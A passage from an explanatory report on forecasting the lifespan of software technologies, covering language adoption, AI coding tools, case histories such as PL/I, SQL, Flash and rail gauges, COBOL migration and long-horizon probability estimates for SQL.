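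In one survey, 1,679 people rated how much 14 factors influenced their choice of programming language for their latest project. Open-source libraries (code that others can reuse) came first, with over 60% calling their availability a medium or strong influence. Four of the top five factors concerned existing code or experience with the language. The simplicity of the language came last, at about 25%.

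People's behavior was consistent with these answers. If a programmer's first language was picked at random from all those on SourceForge, their next project had an 18% chance of using the same one and a 52% chance of using one of the top six. Popularity and prior use together predicted over 75% of all choices.

The programmers surveyed cared most about libraries, which accumulate only with use, so a new language has very few. Growth in the number of libraries is therefore probably a better early sign than excitement about a language's design, although the survey relied on people's own accounts of their reasons. Once a language has a large stock of libraries and code, lock-in may keep people using it whatever they think of it.

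However, a language can gain users quickly, without a new generation of programmers, and can presumably lose them quickly too. Meyerovich and Rabkin found that people kept learning new languages throughout their careers and that programmers of every age knew much the same mix, although they had expected older languages to have older users.

Newer rankings suggest that established popularity lasts better than early excitement. The TIOBE index ranks programming languages by the volume of web search results about them. In February 2013, its top six were Java, C, Objective-C, C++, C# and PHP. By June 2025, Python was first, Java, C, C++ and C# were still in the top five, and Objective-C and PHP had dropped out of the top seven. Objective-C had been popular largely because it was used for iPhone apps, and in 2014 Apple introduced Swift to replace it.

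Python dates from 1991, but according to *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages* (2025), it did not have the most contributors of any language on GitHub until 2024. A forecaster judging Python by its first five years would have had little reason to expect it to reach first place.

### When AI writes the code

Most of this evidence comes from a time when people wrote the code and chose the language themselves. AI coding tools now write much of the code, and they may favour languages that are already popular. *The Matthew Effect of AI Programming Assistants* (Gu, Liang and colleagues, 2025), named after the tendency for the rich to get richer, tested five language models on 3,011 automatically marked programming puzzles from the site LeetCode, in each of nine languages.

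| Language | TIOBE rank, June 2025 | Solved by the best model at the first attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Python | 1 | 80% |
| C | 3 | 68% |
| Go | 7 | 77% |
| Rust | 13 | 71% |
| Erlang | 46 | 24% |
| Racket | Unranked | 21% |

The gap is large, but success does not fall steadily as languages become less popular. Models did better in Go and Rust than in C. They did clearly worst in Erlang and Racket, where most failures were programs that would not compile, the sort of mistake a model makes when it has been trained on too little of a language. A new language would have the same problem. But two languages are a small sample, and the test gave each model only one attempt, with no chance to read the error message and try again.

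In a second test, coding assistants tried to build 17 small applications, such as a library management system, in each of six combinations of web frameworks. The experimenters wrote no code and only passed back error messages so that the assistants could correct their code. Applications in the popular combinations usually worked within one to three attempts, while many in the less popular ones took more than five or never worked. All of these models date from 2024 and 2025, and stronger ones may have narrowed the gap.

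The models also favor some languages over others. *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages* asked models to start projects that called for a fast language such as C, C++ or Rust. They still chose Python 58% of the time. The study suggests that training data alone may not explain this, because an even sample of the code on GitHub would contain a more balanced mix of languages.

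Neither study measured what people went on to use, so neither shows that AI is making popular languages more popular. Some people instead expected AI to make the choice of language matter less, because a programmer who has never learned Rust can ask a model to write it. Familiarity was one of the strongest factors in the 2013 study, and AI probably weakens its influence. But a new language still has few libraries and little code for a model to learn from, so AI could make it easier to switch between established languages and harder for a new one to get started.

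AI has already changed the measures of adoption. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) tracked more than 100,000 developers on GitHub and compared those who used AI tools with similar developers who did not. Tools that complete a line of code raised the number of commits, or recorded changes, by 40%. The cumulative rise was 140% with interactive coding agents and 180% with autonomous agents. But MIT Sloan reported in September 2026 that projects rose by only 50% and releases by 30%. With 2.8 times as many commits and 1.3 times as many releases, a developer who used to make 100 commits per release would make about 215.

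Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to the parts of the work that still depend on people. They estimate that AI and human effort are poor substitutes for each other, so faster coding is soon held up by steps that AI has not sped up. In four app marketplaces, they found a moderate rise in the number of new apps but no increase in total use. Downloads and user reviews did not keep pace with the new releases.

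A forecaster who compares a tool's development activity in 2026 with an older tool's at the same age will overrate the new one. If a tool's commits have doubled since 2022, that may mean only that its developers have started using agents. Studies that count a project as alive if its code is still changing have the same problem, since an agent can keep changing a program that nobody runs. App downloads are a better measure, because people still choose most of the apps they install. Downloads of code libraries are less reliable, because automated systems, including AI agents, may fetch the same library thousands of times.

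## Why some technologies lasted and others disappeared

A tool's early growth is a poor guide to whether it will last, so forecasters also look for causes in past cases. They usually pick something old and ask why it survived. In GOTO Book Club's *Software Technologies that Stand the Test of Time* (2021), eight software practitioners each nominated a lasting technology, among them SQL, the build tool Make and the statistics language R. They credited a stable core, gradual change and an active community. But nobody nominated a dead technology for comparison, such as Adobe Flash, which also had a large community.

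In *The Shock of the Old* (2006), Edgerton argues that historians confuse invention with use. A history organised around inventions makes each new thing look like the replacement for the last. He points out that the German army, remembered for its tanks, took more than half a million horses into the Soviet Union in 1941. A timeline of programming languages has the same fault if it lists PL/I, which IBM meant to succeed Fortran and COBOL, but leaves out that the two older languages went on to matter far more.

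It is more informative to compare two technologies that did the same job at the same time, only one of which lasted. The table lists five such pairs, with the dates of the technology that faded in each.

| Job | Lasted | Faded | Rise | Peak | Decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing business and scientific programs | COBOL (1960) and Fortran (1957) | PL/I | 1964–66 | 1970s | From the 1980s |
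| Querying databases | SQL (1974) | QUEL | Mid-1970s | Early 1980s | 1986–95 |
| Animation and video on web pages | HTML and other open web standards (early 1990s) | Adobe Flash | 1996–2005 | About 2010 | 2010–21 |
| Carrying British trains | Standard gauge (1820s) | Brunel's broad gauge | 1838 | 1860s | 1870s–1892 |
| Holding a long text | Codex, or bound pages (1st century AD) | Roll | Before 2500 BC | Until about AD 200 | AD 200–500 |

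### Three pairs from software

In 1963 IBM and SHARE, an association of IBM customers, formed a committee to design one programming language for both scientists, who mostly used Fortran, and businesses, which mostly used COBOL. The committee designed PL/I, and IBM released the first PL/I compiler in 1966. Anyone making a ten-year forecast then had good reason to expect PL/I to succeed, because IBM sold most of the world's large computers and wanted its customers to switch.

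Most Fortran and COBOL users did not switch to PL/I, because their existing programs worked and the early PL/I compilers were slow. Other manufacturers offered COBOL because the US Department of Defense, a very large customer, insisted on it, but few firms besides IBM put much effort into PL/I. IBM still sells a PL/I compiler, but few people use the language.

COBOL has had a new standard about every twenty years, according to De Programmatica Ipsum's *Alan Perlis And The Evolution Of Programming Languages* (2022). It also has independent implementations. *SEDCoT* (Entin, Gu and colleagues, 2026) notes that one of them, the free compiler GnuCOBOL, passes 9,700 of the 9,748 tests in a US government suite for the 1985 standard. More than 40% of online banking systems use COBOL, according to IBM, as cited in OpenAI's *Advancing coding in low‑resource programming languages*. Fortran has declined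 more. In the view of De Programmatica Ipsum, R and Python have effectively replaced it as the main language of scientific computing, though OpenAI lists weather forecasting and nuclear reactor safety analysis among Fortran's present uses.

SQL and QUEL both grew out of the relational model, which Edgar Codd of IBM proposed in 1970 as a way of organising data in tables. In 1974 Donald Chamberlin and Raymond Boyce of IBM published the language that became SQL. Around the same time, Michael Stonebraker and Eugene Wong's group at Berkeley wrote QUEL for their database Ingres. Several specialists, including the database writer Chris Date, thought QUEL was the better design.

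Oracle began selling an SQL database in 1979. IBM followed in 1981 and released DB2 in 1983, and the American National Standards Institute adopted SQL as a standard in 1986. Nicki Watt, who nominated SQL in the GOTO Book Club discussion, observed that people still use the four basic statements in that standard, although each database has its own dialect.

The company selling Ingres then added SQL to it. Stonebraker's next database, Postgres, used a descendant of QUEL until two Berkeley graduate students replaced it with SQL in the mid-1990s. Its developers renamed it PostgreSQL, and in 2025 more programmers wanted to work with it than with any other database. Someone who bet on the Ingres family in 1980 would have been right that its databases would last, but wrong to expect them to keep QUEL as their main language.

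Flash began in 1996 as an animation program. Adobe acquired it in 2005, the year YouTube launched with Flash as its video player. Browsers could not yet play video by themselves, so sites usually used Flash for video, games and animation, and Adobe said it reached about 99% of internet-connected desktop computers. But each computer needed a plug-in that only Adobe supplied, and Apple never allowed it on the iPhone. In April 2010 Steve Jobs published an open letter criticizing Flash for its security record, its drain on batteries and Adobe's control over it.

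Adobe stopped developing Flash for mobile browsers in November 2011, while Apple, Google, Mozilla and Microsoft each built video and animation into their own browsers. Google reported that the share of desktop Chrome users who visited a page with Flash on a given day fell from 80% in 2014 to 17% in 2017. Adobe stopped supporting Flash at the end of 2020, and its player began blocking Flash content on 12 January 2021. Many simple web pages from the 1990s still open in current browsers.

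The web had itself displaced earlier systems. De Roure (2021), in *My 10 favourite pieces of software over time*, describes Microcosm, which Wendy Hall's team at Southampton built before the web. It had search and could create links between documents automatically. Early websites were hand-written pages, and at one point De Roure's logbook listed only seven sites. But anybody could install free server software from the physics laboratory CERN and publish a site, and De Roure says Microcosm did not last because of the web.

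### Two older pairs

Isambard Kingdom Brunel built the Great Western Railway, which opened in 1838, with rails just over seven feet apart. Most other British lines used 4 feet 8½ inches. Where the two met, porters had to move passengers' luggage and freight from one train to another. A commission set up by Parliament found in 1845 that Britain had about 1,900 miles of the narrower gauge and 274 of the broad. Brunel's engines were faster in its trials, but the commission recommended the narrower gauge for future lines because so much more of it existed.

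An Act of 1846 largely followed the commission's advice, with exceptions that let the Great Western keep building. The company's broad-gauge network kept growing into the 1860s, and the company converted its last stretch over a weekend in May 1892, 47 years after the commission's count. Early lines used a gauge of about 5 feet in Russia and about 5 feet 6 inches in India, and both countries still run trains on those gauges. In each country, the track already in place determined which gauge lasted.

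The change from rolls to bound books, or codices, took much longer. In the 80s AD the Roman poet Martial recommended small parchment codices of his poems to travellers because a reader could hold one in one hand. Colin Roberts and T. C. Skeat, in *The Birth of the Codex* (1983), counted surviving Greek literary manuscripts, nearly all from Egypt. Codices made up about 2% of those from the second century and about 90% of those from the fifth. Anyone who had read Martial and predicted that codices would replace rolls within a hundred years would have been far too early. Rolls also never disappeared completely, as Jewish congregations still read the Torah from them.

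Existing libraries of rolls did not hold the codex back, because papyrus wears out and scribes had to recopy any text that people wanted to keep. An owner could switch from roll to codex at the next copying for very little extra cost, and over two or three centuries ordinary wear gave every text that opportunity.

### Which causes made the difference

Writers on long-lived software usually propose five causes of survival: stored data and running systems that are expensive to move, a shared standard with several independent implementations, few outside dependencies, no owner who can shut the software down, and a lasting need for the job it does. Both members of each pair did the same job, so the fifth cause can explain why either was needed but not why one beat the other. The next table shows which side had the advantage on the other four while the outcome was still open.

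| Cause | PL/I pair | QUEL pair | Flash pair | Gauge pair | Roll pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored data and running systems | Winner | Neither | Loser | Winner | Loser |
| Several independent implementations | Winner | Winner | Winner | Winner | Neither |
| Fewer outside dependencies | Neither | Neither | Winner | Neither | Neither |
| No owner able to end it | Winner | Neither | Winner | Neither | Neither |

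Lock-in through existing systems, the cause people mention most often, favoured the eventual winner in two pairs and the loser in two. It protected COBOL and the standard gauge. It did not save Flash, because people were moving to phones that had never run it, and its huge stock of games and videos was useless there.

Independent implementations were a better predictor, pointing to the winner in four pairs and the loser in none. A coin toss would get all four right about one time in sixteen, so this is suggestive at best, and the evidence would be weaker still if the pairs were chosen differently. Success also attracts implementations. Oracle, for example, copied SQL because it expected IBM to back the language.

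ALGOL 60 fell out of use even though no company owned it and programmers in many countries wrote compilers for it. An international committee that included Alan Perlis published the language in 1960. The original definition left out input and output, so a program that read or printed anything seldom ran unchanged on another machine. Fortran, which had IBM's support and a growing stock of scientific routines, outlived ALGOL by decades, though most languages programmers use now include ideas from ALGOL.

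The evidence on dependencies comes mainly from Flash and from Make, which dates from 1976 and needs little beyond a compiler and a Unix command line. The GOTO Book Club panellists complained that Make treats tabs and spaces differently. Liz Rice, who nominated it, didn't much like it either, but she was using it again thirty-odd years after her student days. Others recalled Ant, a later rival that had mostly disappeared. Make also ships with Unix systems, which may explain its survival just as well as its few dependencies do.

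Some of these advantages were visible early. The gauge commission counted the miles of track in 1845, and in 1966 anyone could have asked how many manufacturers supplied COBOL and how many supplied PL/I. SQL's advantage was hard to see in 1979 but clear by 1983, when IBM was selling DB2. Adobe's control over Flash was obvious throughout, but nobody could tell from it when Flash would end. Flash lasted 24 years under owners who could have ended it at any time. The timing of Google's closures was just as hard to predict, and they came in a burst after a change of chief executive. Nothing known in AD 100 clearly showed that the codex would replace the scroll.

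A technology can last even if the product it was built for fails commercially. NeXT, the company Steve Jobs founded after leaving Apple, built only about 50,000 computers, according to Eberhard Wolff of the same panel. Nobody could have predicted from its sales in 1993 that Apple would later buy the company and use its operating system as the basis for the Mac's and iPhone's software.

### The QWERTY dispute

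The economist Paul David's *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985) made the keyboard the standard example of lock-in. It traced the layout to the typewriters of the 1870s, whose inventors arranged the letters partly to stop the type bars from jamming. Once typists learned to type without looking, in the 1880s and 1890s, three things reinforced each other. Typists' training was useful only on matching machines, each new QWERTY typist made QWERTY machines more attractive to employers, and converting a typist cost far more than converting a machine. August Dvorak patented a rival layout in 1936. David cited wartime US Navy trials in which the gain from Dvorak's layout repaid the cost of retraining within ten days of full-time work. If those results were right, employers missed large savings for decades by keeping QWERTY.

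In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis disputed the evidence that Dvorak's layout was better than QWERTY. They reported that Dvorak was the Navy's expert on time-and-motion studies and had probably run its trials, which compared badly matched groups. They preferred a 1956 study by Earle Strong for the US government. His typists needed about 25 days, at four hours a day, to regain their old speed on Dvorak's layout, and afterwards did no better than QWERTY typists given extra practice. Dvorak's supporters have accused Strong of bias. Liebowitz and Margolis also pointed out that early QWERTY machines had faced many competitors, including in public typing contests, so QWERTY had not won by default.

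Later laboratory studies mostly found Dvorak to be a few per cent faster than QWERTY. If the gain is 5% and retraining takes 100 hours, as it did for Strong's typists, a typist saves a little under three minutes per hour of typing and breaks even after about 2,100 hours. That is more than a year for a full-time typist, and over eight years for somebody who types for an hour every working day. On these figures, staying with QWERTY is reasonable for most people, although on the Navy's figures it would be a very poor choice.

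David later replied that his argument about history did not depend on QWERTY being much worse than its rivals, since early accidents can settle a choice between equally good options. Both sides would have expected QWERTY to survive the fifty years after 1936. For a forecaster, they differ on how large an advantage a rival can have and still lose. Liebowitz and Margolis held that a large enough gain gives somebody a reason to pay for the switch, and the end of Flash fits that view. The history of the broad gauge fits David's view somewhat better, though engineers disagreed about how much its extra speed was worth.

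QWERTY has since moved to touchscreens, which have no type bars to jam. The layout has outlasted the machine that gave rise to it.

### A technology that people still needed

Technologies can also disappear while people still need them. Fogbank is a secret material in some American nuclear warheads. A plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, made it from 1975 to 1989. When the government decided in 2000 to refurbish the warheads, it could no longer make the material. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2009 that officials had kept few records of the process and that almost all the staff who understood it had retired or left.

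Engineers built a new plant, but their early batches of Fogbank did not behave like the old material. According to the Los Alamos laboratory, the original process had relied on an impurity in one ingredient. The workers in the 1980s did not know the impurity mattered, and modern purification removed it. The government succeeded in making Fogbank again only in 2008, after spending tens of millions of dollars.

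Better records of how Fogbank was made would have been of limited help, because nobody had known to write down the impurity. Fogbank had one customer, one factory and a secret recipe, so no outsider could preserve the skill of making it. By contrast, old software that still runs is a complete record of its own behaviour, including anything its authors forgot to document.

### Whether AI weakens lock-in

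Lock-in depends on the cost of switching, and AI may be reducing that cost. Anthropic reported in an October 2026 securities filing that its model Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September. But Anthropic is a young company whose engineers can explain what they want. The work is harder in old systems where, according to OpenAI, the documentation is incomplete, the original developers have retired and some business rules exist only in the code.

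Companies are nevertheless planning large rewrites. PYMNTS's *2 Engineers, Unlimited Tokens and Cisco’s 98% Rewrite* (2026) reports that the network equipment maker Cisco has given an engineer an unlimited AI budget to replace nearly all its old code within two years. It also reports that banks spend up to 85% of their technology budgets on keeping old systems running, which is a clear incentive for such rewrites. The results of Cisco's project will not be known until about 2028.

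The two established ways to translate COBOL are rule-based translators and language models. A rule-based translator such as GnuCOBOL follows the original closely but produces code that people can barely read. In an example from Entin and colleagues, GnuCOBOL turned a short program that checks for repeated values into 283 lines of C, plus 85 lines of supporting files, where a person would need about 20. Language models produce readable code but make more mistakes, partly because they were trained on little COBOL and partly because COBOL has features that other languages lack.

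GnuCOBOL, for example, automatically gives variables a starting value. A program that compares two pieces of text and prints a word if they match will therefore print it even when the user types nothing. A model that translates the visible instructions into C can easily leave this out. Entin and colleagues had a model translate 319 small programs, tested each translation, and gave the model the shortest input that still produced an error. The method beat the best earlier ones by at least 12%.

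The most worrying mistakes are rare ones, because a translated program can be right on most inputs and wrong on a few, as *IRONPROOF* (2026) points out. If a translation is wrong for one input in 10,000, five hundred random tests have only about a 5% chance of revealing it, but a bank processing a million transactions a day would get about a hundred wrong each day. Entin and colleagues reduce the danger by working out which inputs lead down each path in the program. *IRONPROOF* uses a solver that either proves the translation equivalent to the original or produces an input on which the two differ. The proof covers a mathematical representation of the COBOL, so a mistake in that representation could still go undetected.

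IBM sells a COBOL-to-Java translator and has automated much of the checking of its output. *Quality Evaluation of COBOL to Java Code Transformation* (Froimovich, Gal and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that combines fixed checks with a second language model that judges the translation, which reduces manual review. The second model may miss the same errors that the translator makes.

Most published tests of language models on COBOL use small programs. *COBOL-Coder* (2026) tested single files, which do not reflect real mainframe systems, and the experienced COBOL developers it surveyed saw language models as aids to their own work. OpenAI announced in October 2026 that its models had become better at writing and migrating COBOL. The company now tests whether a model can move an existing program to another language without changing what the program does.

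Translating the code is only part of replacing an old system. Nordqvist (2026), in *COBOL still runs critical business systems*, argues that COBOL persists because decades of business rules and data links surround it. Work outside the code can also go badly wrong. When the British bank TSB moved its customers' records to a new system in April 2018, up to 1.9 million people lost access to their accounts. The episode cost the bank about £330 million, and regulators later fined it £48.65 million. As an invented example, suppose that translation makes up 30% of the cost of a billion-dollar replacement, and that testing, moving data and retraining staff make up the rest. Even if translation were free, the replacement would still cost $700 million.

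AI also makes old systems cheaper to keep. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Hands Banks a Shortcut Around Billion-Dollar Core Rewrites* (2026) begins with a bank employee who copies a balance from a decades-old terminal into a newer web form, and presents AI as an alternative to replacing or rewiring such systems. A model that can read COBOL also makes the shortage of COBOL programmers less pressing. AI therefore lowers the cost of both rewriting old systems and maintaining them, and the evidence so far does not show which effect is larger. As with papyrus rolls, replacement may come mostly when a system needs major work anyway.

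### When a discovery retires a standard

Old standards also face a danger unrelated to switching costs, which is that someone may discover a flaw in them. On 5 December 2026 Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI about cryptography, the mathematics that keeps internet traffic private and proves who sent it. Researchers at the two companies, working independently, had found while testing unreleased models that some of the cryptography used online is weaker than people had believed. The flaws are in the mathematics itself, so they were there from the start. The companies named no algorithms, are withholding their methods and see no immediate threat to the public.

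The US government had already acted on the findings. On 2 December the National Security Agency told operators of the most sensitive American networks to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, a newer set of standards designed to withstand quantum computers. In *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026), Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare and had been briefed, advises people to assume the problem affects anything that uses RSA or elliptic curves. Those two methods date from 1977 and 1985 and protect much of the web. The Financial Times reported that the findings do not break RSA-2048, a common form of RSA.

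A cryptographic method's age offers little reassurance against a new kind of attack, even to a forecaster who trusts the Lindy effect. Decades of failed attacks are evidence that the method is sound, but only against the kinds of attacker who have tried. Having several independent implementations protects users if a supplier goes bankrupt or loses interest, but not if the mathematics is flawed, because the flaw affects every implementation.

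The companies have moved up their own switch to post-quantum standards from several years away to the first half of 2027. New purchases for US national security systems must use quantum-resistant methods from 1 January 2027 (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). A presidential order of June 2026 set later dates for other federal systems. The most valuable systems have until 2030 to change how they exchange keys and until 2031 to change their digital signatures, and agencies have until 2035 to finish (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). Otto gives 2030 as the final deadline.

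Earlier retirements took longer than the announcements suggested. SHA-1, a method for producing a short fingerprint of a file, became a US standard in 1995. In 2005 a team led by Xiaoyun Wang showed how to break it in theory, and in 2017 researchers at Google and a Dutch institute produced two different files with the same fingerprint. The US standards agency has told federal bodies to stop using SHA-1 by the end of 2030, 25 years after the theoretical attack. A forecaster in 2005 could have confidently predicted that new systems would stop using SHA-1, but would have been wrong to expect it to disappear within ten years.

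New discoveries can weaken the replacements too. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a new post-quantum signature scheme, and another on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither attack affected systems in use. Around the start of December Anthropic published results on lattices, the mathematical structures behind two of the new American standards. Otto reports that the company found no practical break but became "somewhat less confident" in their mathematics over the long run. The weaknesses announced on 5 December are unrelated to that work and do not affect the new standards.

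Security officials and suppliers now stress that a system's cryptography should be easy to change. TLS, the protocol behind the padlock in a web browser, already allows this because the two computers agree on an encryption method at the start of each connection. Its maintainers banned the once-popular cipher RC4 in 2015, and websites went on using TLS without it.

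## Making a forecast for ten, one hundred and one thousand years

No single method is enough for a forecast about software. Cost trends rarely exist for it, present age leaves out the causes of survival, and most published base rates cover company products or open-source projects. A forecaster can combine the methods in seven steps:

1. Decide whether the forecast is about a function, a standard or a product.
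2. Write a resolution rule.
3. Find a base rate in comparable cases.
4. Adjust it for age.
5. Adjust it for known causes of survival or decline.
6. Add the chance of a shock that would end the whole class at once, as a mathematical discovery can end a family of encryption methods.
7. State a probability for each horizon.

### SQL in 2036, 2126 and 3026

The first example is a standard, SQL. One possible resolution rule is: "On 31 December 2036, organisations will be using at least three independently developed databases that accept the four basic statements of the 1986 SQL standard." The rule should also settle whether AI-written queries count. Here they do, because the forecast is about the standard.

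A rule for 2126 also needs a clause about disasters. In Metaculus' *Forecasting Our World in Data*, a set of forecasts reaching to 2122, most questions resolve as "ambiguous" if the population falls below 5% of its earlier peak or the world economy shrinks below $100 billion a year. A person counts as human only if they are similar enough to the people of 2022 to have children with them using the medicine of 1900, so humanity would count as extinct if everybody had moved their minds into computers. Forecasts with these disaster clauses cover only the futures in which society survives. The SQL forecast below counts a collapse as a failure, so it has to include the chance of one.

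There is still no good base rate for how long programming languages last. A rough substitute is the six languages at the top of the TIOBE index in 2013, all of which were still in use twelve years later. Laplace's rule of succession gives the next such language an 88% (7 in 8) chance of lasting as long. The sample is small, and it is favourable because the languages were already popular. Google's products would still be a worse comparison, because no company can shut down SQL the way Google can shut down a product.

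SQL dates from 1974, so it is 52 years old, and Gott's rule gives it an 84% chance of lasting ten more years (52/62), a 34% chance of lasting one hundred and a 5% chance of lasting one thousand. The ten-year figure is too low, because it implies a one in six chance that almost every organisation will have moved its data out of SQL databases by 2036. By comparison, federal bodies will have had 25 years to stop using SHA-1, which was much easier to replace.

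The known causes of survival favour SQL, which has many independent implementations, no owner who can discontinue it and decades of stored data. Nobody has measured how much such advantages lower the hazard, so halving it is only a guess. If the hazard is half what Gott's rule implies, the chance of lasting *f* more years from age *a* is the square root of Gott's figure.

If a class-wide shock has a 1% chance of happening each year, the chance of avoiding it for *f* years is about e^(−0.01*f*). Multiplying by this gives the second and fourth rows of the table.

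| SQL still in use after | 10 years | 100 years | 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age alone (Gott's rule) | 84% | 34% | 5% |
| Age, with a 1% yearly shock | 76% | 13% | 2 in a million |
| Age, with the hazard halved | 92% | 58% | 22% |
| Hazard halved, with a 1% yearly shock | 83% | 22% | 10 in a million |

The adjustment for a shock should cover only dangers that SQL's first 52 years could not reveal, such as very capable AI or a rare catastrophe. Gott's rule already accounts for the ordinary dangers that SQL has survived, and counting them again would make the forecast too low. Even a new danger would take years to end the use of SQL databases worldwide, so a forecaster could reasonably give SQL a 95% or higher chance of still being in use in 2036.

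The assumed shock matters more as the horizon lengthens. Under Gott's rule, SQL's own hazard falls below the shock's 1% a year in 2074, when SQL will be 100, and stays below it after that. At one thousand years, halving SQL's hazard raises the forecast only from 2 in a million to 10 in a million. Without the shock, the forecast with the halved hazard would be 22%.

### Where a shock rate could come from

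Some published estimates can replace the assumed 1%, though none is about software. Clancy (2023), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, needed an estimate of the yearly chance that the world would change so much that past trends no longer applied. Answers from the 2022 tournament on threats to humanity implied a chance of between 0.05% and 0.7%. The charity evaluator GiveWell used 1.4% for a similar purpose.

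Clancy settled on 2%. Most of that, 1.6 points, was the chance of AI transforming the economy. He took it from a panel whose members put the chance of general AI arriving by 2043 at between 10% and 45%. Another 0.3 points came from economic history, in which productivity growth has had one major break in about 300 years. The last 0.08 points were the chance of human extinction from causes other than AI. The panel gave its views in 2023, so the AI part is out of date.

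Another estimate comes from Metaculus, whose forecasters gave a 16% chance that fewer than 500 million people would be alive in 2122. Spread evenly over a century, that is 0.17% a year. The table combines each rate with Gott's rule for SQL.

| Source of the rate | Yearly rate | 10 years | 100 years | 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clancy, lowest tournament figure | 0.05% | 83% | 33% | 3% |
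| Metaculus, population | 0.17% | 82% | 29% | 0.9% |
| Clancy, highest tournament figure | 0.7% | 78% | 17% | 45 in a million |
| GiveWell | 1.4% | 73% | 8% | 4 in 100 million |
| Clancy's own figure | 2% | 69% | 5% | 1 in 10 billion |

The ten-year answers range from 69% to 83%, so a forecaster can be quite wrong about the shock and still make a useful forecast. The thousand-year answers differ by a factor of about 300 million, so anyone who gives one is mostly restating the rate they assumed.

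These figures also assume that any shock would end SQL. If SQL had an even chance of surviving one, Clancy's 2% chance of a shock would mean a 1% chance of losing SQL.

A forecaster who can't choose between the five rates could average their results with equal weights, which gives 77% for ten years, 18% for one hundred and 0.8% for one thousand. Because of the winnowing Ord describes, over three-quarters of the thousand-year figure comes from the lowest rate, and the figure is more than three thousand times the 2 in a million from the single 1% rate.

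### A new product and an old function

Suppose a company launched an AI coding assistant a year ago. To estimate its chance of lasting ten years, the ten-year base rate from Google's products, 43%, is a better starting point than the 9% from Gott's rule, which Gott warned against using on something so new. Even 43% may be too high, because competitors can copy an assistant quickly and its owner can withdraw it at any time. The company may also keep the name while replacing everything behind it, so the resolution rule has to define what counts as the same product.

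The function of storing records is about 5,200 years old, since people in Mesopotamia were keeping accounts on clay tablets around 3200 BC. That is a hundred times the age of SQL, so under Gott's rule record storage has the same chance of lasting another thousand years as SQL has of lasting another ten.

| Age alone | 10 years | 100 years | 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI coding assistant, age 1 | 9% | 1% | 0.1% |
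| SQL, age 52 | 84% | 34% | 5% |
| Storing records, age 5,200 | 99.8% | 98% | 84% |

A shock that ended SQL would probably leave record-keeping intact, so the forecast for record-keeping needs a much lower shock rate. Applying Clancy's annual rate of 0.08% for extinction from causes other than AI reduces the thousand-year figure from 84% to 38%. Even for one of humanity's oldest habits, the thousand-year forecast depends heavily on the assumed shock rate. The forecast about record-keeping is far more likely to be right than the one about SQL, but it doesn't help a programmer decide what to learn.

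### Forecasts to 2122

In 2022 Metaculus asked forecasters to predict 30 measures from the statistics site Our World in Data for 2023, 2025, 2032, 2052 and 2122. The earlier dates serve as checkpoints. About 20 professional forecasters, chosen from Metaculus's most accurate 2%, answered 20 of the questions, and members of the public could answer all 30. The organisers offered $8,000 in prizes for accuracy in 2023 and another $8,000 for 2025. For the later dates they paid for good comments instead, because forecasters could not wait until 2122 for an accuracy prize.

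None of the questions is about a particular program or standard. The closest are about internet use, the fastest supercomputer and the computation used to train AI.

The public forecast on Metaculus' *What will be the annual number of objects launched into space* was close at its first checkpoint. The median forecast for 2023 was 2,705, and the count was about 2,660. For 2025, the middle half of the forecasts ran from about 2,750 to 5,350, a twofold range. For 2122, it ran from about 27,000 to 11.8 million, a more than 400-fold range.

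The professionals' median forecast for 2025 was close on objects launched into space, at 4,300 against the 4,510 counted by Our World in Data. The professionals were much further off on the largest AI training run. They expected it to use about 3 × 10²⁵ calculations, while the research group Epoch AI estimates that the largest known run used about 5 × 10²⁶. They also expected about a billion people to be living in liberal democracies. The Swedish institute V-Dem put the number at 0.6 billion, partly because it no longer classed the United States as a liberal democracy.

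By then, some questions had lost the data needed to score them. The US genome institute's series on the cost of sequencing stops in 2022, and the terrorism database used for another question has closed. If 2 in 30 measures disappear every three years, only about 10% will last a century. Two cases are too few to estimate a reliable rate, but they suggest that many of the 2122 forecasts will be impossible to score even if society is thriving.

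The forecasters also expected some concepts to disappear. Several thought that by 2052 "AI company" could mean almost any company. They were also predicting trust in government in OECD countries, and some doubted that the OECD would exist in 2122. The term "database" could likewise lose its current meaning by 2126, so the rule for SQL names particular statements that a database must accept.

One professional forecast supercomputer speed by extrapolating past growth. For his median, he used the average growth from 2011 to 2022, a factor of 1.53 a year, and for his upper estimate, the average since 1993, a factor of 1.74 a year. The two estimates differ by a factor of 3.6 after ten years and nearly 400,000 after a hundred. As with cost trends, a small uncertainty in the growth rate dominates a long forecast.

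Forecasters' good results in 2023 and 2025 are weak evidence that their forecasts for 2122 will be accurate. Over one to three years, they can do well by staying close to the latest figures, but the answers to hundred-year questions depend on AI, war and other upheavals that this method leaves out.

### How the effects of a choice fade

Choosing a standard is also an attempt to affect the future, and the effect may not last. *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, by the philosopher Christian Tarsney, models how effects fade over very long times. Longtermism is the view that what people ought to do now depends mainly on the possible effects on the far future. A natural objection is that nobody can predict those effects.

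In Tarsney's model, an action makes it more likely that the world will be in a better state, for example one in which civilisation has survived. The benefit lasts until what he calls an exogenous nullifying event, such as a later war that destroys the civilisation anyway, or the rise of a new civilisation where the old one had died out.

Tarsney assumed that such events have a constant yearly probability, *r*, more than a thousand years from now. In a talk on the paper, Tarsney (2019) explained that the chance of none having happened after *t* years is then e^(−*rt*). This is the same formula as for the shock to SQL.

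His example compares two ways of spending $1 million. Public health programmes would give people an expected 10,000 extra years of healthy life. Research on preventing pandemics would slightly raise the chance that humanity survives the next thousand years. He estimated that $1 million buys about two trillionths of humanity's labour over that time, and assumed that devoting all of that labour to survival would raise the chance by one percentage point. The money therefore raises it by *p* = 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. If humanity stays on Earth at a constant size, the expected gain is about:

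gain = *p* × *V* / *r*

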